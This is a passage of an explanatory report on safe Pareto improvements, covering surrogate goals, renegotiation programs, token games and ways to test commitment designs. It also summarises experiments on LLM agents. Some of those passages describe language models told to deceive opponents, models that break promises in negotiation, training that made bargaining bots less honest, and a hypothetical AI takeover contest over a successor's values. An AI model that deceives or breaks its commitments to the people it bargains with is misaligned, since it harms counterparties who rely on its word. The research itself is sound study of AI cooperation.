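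In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer called this kind of arrangement a safe Pareto improvement. It is a change in how players play a game that leaves every player at least as well off, however they would have played it before, and makes someone better off in at least one case. An ordinary compromise lacks this guarantee. If each driver in Chicken expects the other to swerve, a coin toss to decide who swerves looks worse to both, so they will reject it. A safe improvement leaves neither worse off, whichever of them is right.

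*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) gives the example of two countries about to fight over a territory. If they can agree on each side's odds of winning the war, they could instead hold a lottery with the same odds. Suppose the territory is worth 100, fighting costs each side 10, and A would win 70% of the time. War is then worth 60 to A and 20 to B, while the lottery is worth 70 and 30. B gains 10 by accepting the lottery instead of fighting, even if it believes it deserves half the territory.

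### Giving threats a different target

A surrogate goal serves the same purpose when one party threatens another. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Tobias Baumann describes it as a goal that an agent did not previously care about but adds to its existing goals in the hope that threats will target it instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann published the first account in 2017.

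In the blackmail example from earlier sections, A gains 30 units if B pays. If A carries out the threat, A loses 10 and B loses 40. Suppose B builds an AI to act for it, with a strong dislike of some harmless event, such as the smashing of a particular worthless vase. A would lose only 9 by smashing the vase. The AI gives in to threats against the vase exactly as often as B would have given in to the original threat, say 40% of the time.

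A gains an average of 6 from the original threat (0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 10) and 6.6 from threatening the vase, so it switches. B's average loss, measured by what B originally cared about, falls from 36 to 12 because A now carries out its threats on the vase.

The AI doesn't need to care about the vase, as long as it responds to both kinds of threat the same way. But the 1 unit that A saves makes threats slightly more attractive. B could previously deter A by giving in less than 25% of the time, and now has to give in less than 23%.

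*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) examines what happens when only the threatener knows how much it would lose by carrying out each kind of threat. For example, A's allies might find smashing the vase so strange that A would lose 12 by doing it. A would then stick to the original threat. B could get A to threaten the vase instead by giving in to vase threats more than about 43% of the time, but at that rate a blackmailer who would lose 9 would average 7.7 instead of 6.6. B therefore can't easily divert threats reliably without also rewarding them.

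### Programs that renegotiate after a clash

A renegotiation program adds a fallback to an existing bargaining program. In DiGiovanni's example, A and B negotiate over which values to build into a successor AI. A's original program demands a 50% share for A's values. B's demands 80% for B's values and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. If they both run these programs, B triggers the device.

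Each side then adds a clause to its program that takes effect only if the other side has such a clause too. The program's demand stays the same, but if the demands clash, it proposes that both sides attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%, so they still clash, but the resulting contest is less destructive.

DiGiovanni and colleagues define the procedure as follows:

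1. Check whether the other program can renegotiate. If it can't, follow the original program.
2. Work out what the two original programs would do to each other.
3. Apply each program's renegotiation rule, which replaces some bad outcomes with outcomes that are at least as good for both players.
4. If both rules lead to the same outcome, play it. Otherwise, do what the original programs would have done.

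DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player loses nothing by adding a renegotiation clause if nobody punishes it for being willing to renegotiate. If the other program can't renegotiate, it treats the player as it would have treated the original program. If the two programs propose different improvements, they fall back on their original behaviour. If they propose the same improvement, both do at least as well as before. To conclude that players will add the clause, DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that players prefer to renegotiate when they expect the same payoff either way.

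### A guaranteed minimum

The two programs still have to specify the same improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce this problem by letting each program list a set of acceptable outcomes, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. The players have to use the same selection rule, but they have no reason to fight over which one, because they can reach any result under any rule by changing their sets.

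The guaranteed minimum, called the Pareto meet minimum, is the least a player gets in any efficient outcome. In the earlier game of Chicken, a crash gave each driver −100, and if only one swerved, that driver got −1 and the other got 5. The worst efficient outcome for a driver is to give way, so the minimum is −1. Suppose two drivers' original programs would make them crash. The proof then works like this:

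1. The first driver adds to its set all the outcomes in which the second gets exactly −1 and the first gets between −1 and 5.
2. The second driver could have got −1 by giving way completely, so these additions don't reward it for holding out. The theorem assumes that the first driver is certain of this. It expects the second driver to leave its own set unchanged, or at most to add some of the same outcomes.
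3. If the second driver accepts none of the additions, nothing changes. If it accepts some, the result is at least as good for both as before, provided that adding better outcomes for both never causes the selection rule to pick a worse one.
4. The first driver therefore can't lose by making the additions. By the same argument, the second can't lose by adding the outcomes in which the first gets −1.
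5. The two sets of additions overlap where both get −1, for example if both swerve and each gives up 1 unit. Neither driver can now end up with less than that.

The sets have to depend on the other program because an outcome that helps against one opponent could displace a better outcome against another.

The argument doesn't hold above the minimum. If the first driver also offered outcomes in which the second got 2, the second would have a reason to remove the first driver's favourite outcome from its own list and hold out for the 2. More rounds of renegotiation don't solve this. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players who expect a generous offer in the last round may make only tiny concessions until then, and end up barely above the minimum.

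In the division of 100, the minimum depends on how much the parties can demand. If the only possible demand is 60, each party is sure of at least 40. If either can demand everything, an outcome that leaves one side with nothing is efficient, so the minimum is 0, the same as in a breakdown. The theorem therefore protects parties from outcomes worse than surrender, such as a nuclear war, but not from losing everything they were bargaining over.

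Macé and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky's 2013 rule for disagreements about fairness gives the same minimum when everyone follows it. The theorem adds a reason for each player to adopt such a rule individually. It requires that the players know each other's payoffs, can read each other's programs, and each choose a program without regard to how that choice might influence the others. It doesn't require them to predict each other correctly.

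### When a cheaper clash raises demands

A fallback can also change what the parties demand, much as insurance can make people less careful. In the original division of 100, each party locks in a demand for 60 with probability 1/5. Suppose a clash now leaves each party with c units instead of nothing. If each locks in with probability p, locking in yields 60 × (1 − p) + c × p and staying flexible yields 50 × (1 − p) + 40 × p. The two yields are equal when p = 10/(50 − c).

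| What a clash leaves each party | Chance that each locks in 60 | Chance of a clash | Each party's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 10 | 25% | 6% | 47.5 |
| 30 | 50% | 25% | 45 |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 40 |

Both parties do worse as the fallback improves. In the last row, the fallback equals the minimum that the theorem guarantees when 60 is the only possible demand. If the parties had kept locking in only 20% of the time, this fallback would have raised their average from 48 to 49.6. Instead, they lock in more often, and their average falls to 40. The fallback is still an improvement for any given pair of demands, but it changes which demands the parties make.

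DiGiovanni discusses two conditions meant to deal with this:

- **Participation independence:** a party makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the fallback.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** a party makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that the other side would not take part.

A party that demands 60 whether or not the other side takes part meets the first condition, but it violates the second if it would have demanded only 50 had it known the other side wouldn't take part.

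Participation independence means that joining won't raise the demand B faces. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' setting, this holds automatically, because the parties choose their programs independently and the added clause doesn't change the original demand. But it doesn't prevent the losses in the table, where both parties lock in more often because they expect a fallback to exist, not because they have seen the other side join.

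Foreknowledge independence would prevent those losses and limit the harm if the other side turned out not to have a fallback. Without it, a party that locks in half the time because it expects a clash to leave it with 30 would clash with an ordinary opponent 10% of the time instead of 4%, and get nothing from each clash.

DiGiovanni leaves open whether foreknowledge independence is necessary and calls his definitions of both conditions provisional. Foreknowledge independence is also hard to maintain. If B still locks in only 20% of the time and a clash is worth 40, A averages 56 by always locking in. A designer would need to fix the rule for making demands before the fallback can influence it, or let the other side check what the party would have demanded without the fallback, which raises the difficulties described in the previous section.

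### An offer that is too generous

The published algorithm for the guaranteed minimum has a related problem. It offers the minimum to any opponent whose program uses the set-based procedure, no matter how aggressively that program renegotiates. DiGiovanni credits this objection to Lukas Finnveden.

As calculated earlier, holding out for 5 in Chicken is better than accepting a coin toss worth 2 only if the other driver is more than 97% likely to give in. If both drivers get −1 when they fail to agree, instead of crashing, that threshold falls to 50%.

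The obvious fix is to offer the fallback only to opponents that don't bargain harder because of it. An opponent that bargained harder would then lose the protection that made doing so worthwhile. DiGiovanni thinks this fix looks straightforward, but nobody has yet formally confirmed that it works.

Even the repaired version assumes that opponents respond to the exact terms of a program. They might prefer to look only at cruder information, such as whether a program has a fallback at all, because looking more closely could leave them open to exploitation. Opponents without fallbacks of their own might then bargain harder against everyone who has one, which would make having a fallback a disadvantage.

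### Token games

Renegotiation changes incentives because it improves only the outcome of a clash. A token game improves every outcome in a way that leaves incentives unchanged. The players commit in advance to real actions for each possible result of a game that has no consequences of its own. For example, each player might write a word on a piece of paper and turn it over at the same time as the others, with each combination of words determining what they actually do. If the payoffs of the token game equal the original payoffs multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, the two games are strategically the same, so players should play them in the same way.

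In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) give the example of two countries disputing part of a newly navigable seaway. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Each could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's waters, but if only one country does so, international outrage leaves that country worse off. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore expect both countries to claim only the disputed part. The token game turns each country's payoff v into 0.6v + 2.

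| What the countries choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both make announcements | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First sends its navy, second makes an announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The extra payoff comes from options the countries would never have chosen by themselves. If both claim the whole seaway and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1. Doing this two thirds of the time in the first country's favour and one third in the second's gives averages of 5 and 2. When both send token navies, they reach −4 by actually fighting half the time and sharing control the other half. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld's table has −5.5 for this outcome, which doesn't fit their own formula.)

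An outside observer can check afterwards whether the countries kept their commitments, so courts or reputation could enforce them. A change to a delegate's goals is harder to check, because the other side needs to see how the delegate makes decisions.

Token games, however, don't help with the division of 100. When A gets 60 and B gets 40, neither can gain without the other losing, so the token game must leave A's 60 unchanged. The same is true of A's 50 in an even split. A rule of the form mv + b that leaves two different numbers unchanged leaves every number unchanged, so a clash must still be worth 0.

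### Selling the cost of a crash

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this problem by adding an outside bettor. In their version of Chicken, each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The drivers' payoffs add up to 6 in every outcome except a crash.

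The drivers agree to play a token game and then actually swerve whatever the result. They also sell a security, a contract that pays its holder when the token game ends in a crash. They settle up as follows:

| Token result | Payment between the drivers | Payment to the holder | Final payoffs, before adding the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | None | None | 3, 3 |
| One dares | The driver who swerved pays the other 2 | None | 5, 1 |
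| Both dare | None | 12 from each | −9, −9 |

A token crash hurts each driver as much as a real one would, so they have the same reasons to swerve. But the 24 units that a real crash would have destroyed now go to the holder of the security, who is willing to pay for them in advance.

If nothing singles out one driver to swerve, each dares with probability 1/6. The chance of a token crash is then 1/36, and the security is worth 24/36 = 2/3. Without the scheme, the drivers' expected payoffs total 16/3, or about 5.33. A bettor who pays the full 2/3 raises the total to 6, the most the game allows. Each driver gets an extra 1/3 whatever happens, so the payment doesn't affect how either plays.

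The same method works in the division of 100. There is a 4% chance that both parties lock in 60, so a security that pays 100 in that case is worth 4 units. Splitting those 4 units raises each party's average from 48 to 50. By contrast, a fallback that left each party with 10 after a clash lowered the average to 47.5.

The scheme is the reverse of insurance, since the players receive money at the start and pay out when things go badly. Only the bettor needs to estimate the odds, and the bettor may lose money. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add three safeguards. The players make no other commitments before the sale, because they could use them to make a crash more likely and so raise the price. The bettor, who would profit from a crash, has no influence over the players. And the players don't learn the price until the game is over, so it can't change their beliefs about each other.

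If nobody is willing to estimate the odds, two groups playing separate games could swap securities. In either version, someone has to be able to collect the payments, because a driver who expects to escape a debt of 12 has less reason to swerve.

### Better than the default, but perhaps not the best option

Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the case for safe Pareto improvements. In his work with Conitzer, players send delegates, and an improvement changes the game the delegates play. The proof shows that everyone does better than if the delegates had played the original game, but not that the improvement beats every other set of instructions a player could have given.

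For example, suppose A expects 90% of opponents to stay flexible. A delegate that locks in 60 units one fifth of the time averages 50, and selling a security raises that to 52. But a delegate told to lock in 60 every time averages 54, so A might choose that delegate instead.

One response is to look for changes that improve on any instructions, including aggressive ones. For example, A can keep its order to lock in every time and add a fallback to it. If a clash then leaves each party with 10, A averages 55 instead of 54. DiGiovanni and colleagues take this approach by letting renegotiation start from any program. Oesterheld has suggested that an agent should adopt a surrogate goal first, then choose its other commitments with that goal in place.

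### Which improvement to choose

Several safe improvements may be available, and the players can disagree about which to use. In the dispute over territory, A might accept only a lottery that follows the odds of winning the war, while B insists on equal odds. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. It is itself a bargaining problem, and if the players fail to solve it, they return to their original clash.

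Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how common this is by generating 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions, with every payoff drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They removed the actions that no sensible player would choose and looked for several kinds of improvement. To measure gains, they treated all remaining outcomes as equally likely. The last column below is calculated from their results.

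| Method | Games with an improvement | Games where both players can gain | Share of those where the players' favourites differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 8% | 8% | 35% |
| The same, with payments | 10% | 10% | 53% |
| Token game | 9% | 8% | 39% |
| The same, with payments | 46% | 13% | 63% |
| Changing the delegates' goals | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| The same, with payments | 12% | 12% | 61% |

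Letting players pay each other makes token games useful in far more situations, but it also makes agreement harder because the players can divide the gains in more ways. Players who change their delegates' goals almost always prefer the same improvement when payments aren't possible, but usually prefer different ones when they are. When the players disagree, payments also leave each with a smaller share of its best possible gain, whether they adopt the other player's favourite improvement or a compromise based on the Nash bargaining solution.

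In most of the games where payments make a token game worthwhile, only one player can gain. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example is a game of Chicken in which the first driver gets 6 instead of 5 for daring alone. Payments can raise the first driver's crash payoff from −9 to −6, but the second driver's stays at −9. The second driver loses nothing by agreeing but has no reason to agree.

These frequencies probably overstate how often payments would help in bargaining. In a game with random payoffs, two outcomes almost never tie for the highest total, but when two parties divide a fixed amount, every split has the same total. This is why payments alone cannot produce an improvement in the division of 100. The experiments also assume that both players know what each improvement is worth to the other. In practice, that value depends on private expectations, which a player may misrepresent to get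 better terms.

### Keeping the option open

An early commitment can make a later fallback impossible. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then kills everyone who could give that approval, the AI can't adopt a surrogate goal even to avoid further destruction. The developers could prevent this by allowing an exception for surrogate goals when no human is reachable. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current language models recommend commitments that would rule out fallbacks.

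A party may also have to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes other bargaining commitments. That way, it still has something to lose from threats against that goal when it sets its demands. If it sets its demands first and expects a surrogate goal to absorb the threats later, it has a reason to ask for more.

That would give designers another reason to act early, but unlike locking in a demand for 60, adopting a fallback first takes nothing from the other side. A party that must make its demand immediately can at least word it so that a fallback can apply later. "I demand 60, and if we clash I will accept any outcome that is better for both of us than a breakdown" goes too far, because an opponent could then hold out for 99. It is safer for the party to accept only outcomes that give the opponent no more than it would have got by conceding the 60.

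## Testing a design against exploiters, early movers and rival designs

A fallback can reward an opponent for asking for more, and other clauses can fail in ways the designer doesn't notice. The designer can catch many of these mistakes by testing the design against opponents chosen to be difficult before anyone relies on it.

### A test procedure

1. Write down the exact terms, including every acceptance probability, what the party can see and when it can see it.
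2. Play the design against a copy of itself. Then delay the news, so that neither copy sees the other's demand in time.
3. Search for the best response. An opponent that has read the design tries every demand, and every moment for making it, and keeps whatever pays it most.
4. Play the design against a party that demands 80 whatever happens.
5. Play it against a similar design with a different fairness standard, preferably written by someone who hasn't seen the original.
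6. Play it against a party that commits before either side can see the other's commitment. Then let each side see the other's commitment first in turn, and compare the results.
7. After any repair, repeat every step.

The tester should record the design's own payoff each time, to see what its owner loses by using it, and the opponent's payoff, to see what behaviour the design rewards.

### Four designs on 100 units

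**Plain 60** demands 60 whatever happens. **Yielding 60** demands 60 but gives way to any earlier demand. **Graded 50** uses graded acceptance with a fair share of 50. The last design adds a fallback that gives each party 10 after a breakdown. The rules of play are as follows:

- The tested party publishes its design, which binds it, before the game starts.
- Each party demands 40, 50, 60 or 80. If the demands fit within 100, each party gets what it demanded.
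- If they don't fit, a party that gives way takes what the other's demand leaves. If neither gives way, there is a breakdown.
- Yielding 60 looks for earlier demands once, just before it makes its own. When two yielding parties meet, chance decides which goes first, and the other sees its demand in time.
- Graded 50 asks for 50. It accepts the remaining 40 from a party that demands 60 with probability 0.82, and the remaining 20 from a party that demands 80 with probability 0.60. If two graded parties disagree, a coin toss decides which of them responds to the other's demand.
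- The rival to each demand for 60 is the same kind of design with a demand for 50. The rival to Graded 50 considers 60 its own fair share, and accepts 50 with probability 0.78.
- The unseen early mover locks in 60 without having read the design, and the tested party learns of this only after making its own demand.

The tested party's average payoff comes first in each cell.

| Design | Copy | Best responder | Fixed on 80 | Rival standard | Unseen early mover | Tests it fails |
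|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 60 | 0, 0 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Clash, timing |
| Yielding 60 | 50, 50 | 20, 80 | 20, 80 | 55, 45 | 0, 0 | Exploitation, timing, and clash when news is late |
| Graded 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 12, 48 | 35.9, 44.1 | 32.8, 49.2 | Clash and timing, both in part |
| Graded 50 with fallback, same probabilities | 50, 50 | 16, 52 | 16, 52 | 37.9, 46.1 | 34.6, 51 | Exploitation, and clash and timing in part |
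| Graded 50 with fallback, lower probabilities | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 15.4, 47.8 | 36.3, 44.1 | 33.4, 49 | Clash and timing, both in part |

Plain 60 gets the best result in the table, 60 against a best responder, but gets nothing against any other opponent. Yielding 60 avoids a clash with its copy but lets anyone who reads it and moves first take 80. It also clashes with the unseen early mover, because it checks for an earlier commitment only once. If it checked again when news of that commitment arrived, it would get 40 and the early mover would get 60, which would reward rushing to commit.

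No opponent averages more than 50 against Graded 50. Its weak point is the rival with a different standard, because one in five of their negotiations breaks down. It still gains from being seen first, though only half as much as Plain 60 does.

The table is based on the assumption that the other side believes the commitment and can check it, so the designer has to test both separately. To test belief, the designer can work out what the party would gain by breaking its own rule. When the draw requires Graded 50 to refuse an offer of 40, the party gives up 40 units, so the penalty for ignoring the draw has to exceed 40. With the fallback it gives up only 30, which makes the refusal easier to believe. But the other side then has to check that the fallback exists as well as how the draw works.

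### Why the acceptance probabilities must change

Adding the fallback without changing anything else makes Graded 50 exploitable. An opponent that makes a fair demand gets 50, but one that demands 60 now averages 0.82 × 60 + 0.18 × 10 = 51, and one that demands 80 averages 0.60 × 80 + 0.40 × 10 = 52. The opponent gains only 2 units by demanding 80, but the tested party's average falls from 50 to 16.

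The copy test doesn't reveal this flaw, because two copies both demand 50 and never need the fallback. Tests against the best responder, the party fixed on 80 and the unseen early mover do reveal it, because each of these opponents gets more than 50.

To repair the design, let c be what the fallback gives the proposer. As before, F is the responder's fair share, x the offer and p the probability of accepting it. An unfair offer doesn't pay if

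p × (100 − x) + (1 − p) × c < 100 − F, or equivalently p < (100 − F − c)/(100 − x − c).

With F = 50 and c = 10, the limit for an offer of 40 falls from 0.833 to 0.80, and the limit for an offer of 20 falls from 0.625 to 0.571. The last row of the table uses 0.78 and 0.54. (It also lowers the rival's probability of accepting 50 from 0.78 to 0.73, for the same reason.)

Under the repaired design, the tested party refuses more often, which offsets much of the fallback's benefit. The party's average rises from 32.8 to 33.4 against a demand for 60, and from 12 to 15.4 against a demand for 80. If the fallback gives the proposer 50 or more, no acceptance probability can deter unfair demands, because the proposer would do at least as well by provoking a breakdown.

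Alternatively, the fallback could give 10 to the responder and nothing to a party that demanded more than half. The old probabilities would then still work, and the tested party would average 34.6 when facing a demand for 60. But a rival that sincerely considers 60 its fair share would have little reason to agree to this.

### Learning agents trained on different norms

Researchers have run some of these tests on artificial agents. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) trained agents separately and then paired them, which resembles the test against a rival standard.

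In one of their games, two players each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. A player trained to maximise the total payoff chooses Bach, and a player trained to avoid inequality chooses Stravinsky. Both norms are impartial, but these two players get nothing when they meet.

In a more complicated game, two agents collected coins on a grid. They could collect some coins only by moving onto them together, and others only alone. Always collecting the shared coins gave the highest total but favoured one agent. Under the norm against inequality, the other agent could sometimes take a coin for itself. The scores below run from 0, for failed cooperation, to 1, for the best result under either norm. Rows show the norm of the agent in one role, and columns show the norm of the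 agent in the other.

| | Highest total | Less inequality | Either norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either norm** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

One mismatched pair of norms scored 0.12, but the same pair scored 0.92 with the roles swapped. A tester who tried only one arrangement could easily have missed the problem. Stastny and colleagues found that agents sometimes mistook a partner following the other norm for a cheater and punished it, which probably explains the low score.

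Agents that could follow either norm did much better. When such an agent detected that its partner was following a different impartial norm, it picked a norm again at random. It punished only behaviour that fitted neither norm. Replacing one agent in the worst pair with a flexible one raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was replaced.

Flexible agents are also exploitable, since one that accepts either norm ends up following whichever norm a stubborn partner insists on. Stastny and colleagues prove a limit on how far a design can avoid this. If two norms each lead to an equilibrium but mixing them leaves both players worse off, neither player can get more from the mixture than it would get under the norm it likes less. A policy that exceeds this limit against a rival norm is no longer in equilibrium, so someone can gain by departing from it. In the concert game, the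 limit is 2 for the player who prefers Bach and 1 for the other. These are also the minimum payoffs that the renegotiation programs in the previous section guarantee.

In later work, Zhu and colleagues trained agents to propose actions and then decide whether to commit to the joint plan. In several social dilemmas, these agents earned more than agents trained independently, agents that could pay each other under contracts, and agents with a mediator. But the Prisoner's Dilemma, the paper's main illustration, has only one obvious way to cooperate, so success there doesn't show that agents can settle a disagreement about norms.

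### Language models that read each other's code

Language models have made program games much easier to study, because researchers can ask a model to write its own strategy as a program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested whether models understand such programs. Each model read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted, for each one, whether that strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

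Models were significantly less accurate with programs that make random choices. This matters for graded acceptance, which deters greed only if opponents understand what they would lose from a random refusal.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other over ten rounds of revision. Between rounds, each copy could read the program its opponent had just used. Some copies were told only to maximise their score, others were told to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group was allowed to deceive whenever it helped.

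The deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents. Both they and the pure score-maximisers exploited the cooperative agents, but only moderately. Programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and relied more on past behaviour afterwards. The agents still adapted between rounds, and more than 90% of the later programs showed some reaction to the opponent's previous program.

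To see which type would last, the researchers simulated a population in which types that earned more than average became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In a game of collecting coins, the score-maximisers displaced both. Which types survived depended on the game, which is a reason to test a design in a game similar to the one it will be used in.

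### Language models under binding agreements

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation. It tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in every match-up across four social dilemmas. In two of the conditions, the models designed the commitment themselves. Each proposed either a contract with payments between players or a mediator that would act for everyone who delegated to it. The models then voted on the proposals and played under the winning one.

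The table gives average payoffs, where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which more successful models became more common.

| Condition | All models equally common | After the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
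| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Changing partners every round and giving players a record of each new partner's past behaviour raised payoffs only to 0.32. Adding information about the partner's earlier partners lowered them to 0.23. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller records, mediators and contracts can all support full cooperation in equilibrium, so the differences come from how the models behaved. A proof that a good equilibrium exists therefore doesn't show that agents will reach it.

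Contracts helped the models cooperate, but the average for contracts also does not show how unevenly the models shared the gains. Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45.

The wording of an agreement matters too. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players cross a board by handing in coloured chips, and each holds chips the other needs. Players could promise to cover each other's later moves, but without a contract they broke 32% of those promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models.

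In some games, the players could first negotiate a binding contract. One kind of contract was written as code that transferred the chips automatically, and a player that didn't have the chips it owed lost all its points. Another kind stayed in ordinary language, and a separate model decided at each move whether the contract applied. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79% of the time with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with ordinary-language contracts.

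Contracts in ordinary language and contracts in code covered about the same number of moves, usually too few for both players to finish. Players with ordinary-language contracts then made fewer of the extra trades they needed. In 94% of their refusals to trade, they reasoned that the contract made the trade unnecessary, compared with 74% under coded contracts. A vague commitment can therefore be worse than none if the parties assume it covers more than it does.

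On boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker player's average reward by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. But every match in the study paired a model with a copy of itself, so the experiment covers only the copy test and can't show how these contracts would fare against an opponent looking for weaknesses.

### Fallbacks and irreversible commitments

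Experiments on fallbacks have only just begun. The researchers behind *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (April 2026) knew of no earlier experiments on safe Pareto improvements. The paper compares how an unmodified model responds to ordinary threats with how a modified one responds to threats against its surrogate goal. The responses should match, because a model that gives in more readily to one kind of threat gives opponents a reason to use that kind. The researchers also measured whether the changes made the models worse at answering ordinary test questions.

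DiGiovanni describes two groups of tests that the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to run on language models. Tests of behaviour would check whether models recommend commitments incompatible with fallbacks, including when a user asks for one, and whether they overlook an obviously suitable fallback. Tests of reasoning would check whether models misunderstand the idea after reading about it, treat disputed questions as settled, or commit in a high-stakes situation without investigating alternatives, despite having the time and tools to do so.

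The tests would begin with conversations, then move to negotiations in which models delegate to other agents, and then to more elaborate simulated environments. The Center also wants to know whether giving a model material about fallbacks improves its answers. The agenda links to one preliminary example but reports no results. It focuses on clear mistakes rather than a model's general bargaining style, partly because changing that style could have harmful side effects.

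DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, so a short test could easily miss them. If a model endorsed a reckless commitment in 1 of every 200 such prompts, a test of 100 would find no example 61% of the time. A tester would need about 600 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### What the results depend on

The choice of opponents can reverse the ranking of two designs. If the five opponents in the 100-unit table are equally common, Plain 60 averages 12 units and Graded 50 averages 36. But if more than about 77% of opponents are best responders and the other four types are equally common, Plain 60 has the higher average. A developer who tests only against compliant opponents will therefore tend to favour designs like Plain 60, which clash with nearly all other opponents.

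Tewolde and colleagues make the same point about language models, whose performance in such games can be measured only relative to a population of agents. In one game with contracts, a Qwen model ranked second of six when all the models were equally common, but second from last after the simulation had made the more successful models more common.

Instructions also matter. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares models bargaining over supply contracts with a known equilibrium, and cautions that the shares each side obtained reflect a common set of prompts and don't measure a model's inherent bargaining tendencies. The same model might bargain harder with a different prompt.

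Later models may also behave differently from the ones researchers have tested. When Tewolde and colleagues had models play a single round with no mechanism, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the newer models almost always defected. Someone who had tested a commitment only against GPT-4o would have greatly overestimated how often the newer models would cooperate.

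Further training can change behaviour too. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training models to get better deals made them stronger but less honest bargainers. Training buyer and seller together led to an aggressive outcome that favoured the seller and left the two with less in total than the untrained models got. A developer therefore needs to repeat the tests after retraining a model, even if the written terms of its commitments haven't changed.

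Some properties of a design don't depend on which opponents the tester chose. If Graded 50's draws are final and both sides know there are 100 units, any opponent that demands 60 or 80 averages less than 50 units against it, however capable the opponent is. But the 35.9 units that Graded 50 averages against a rival standard could change with a different rival.
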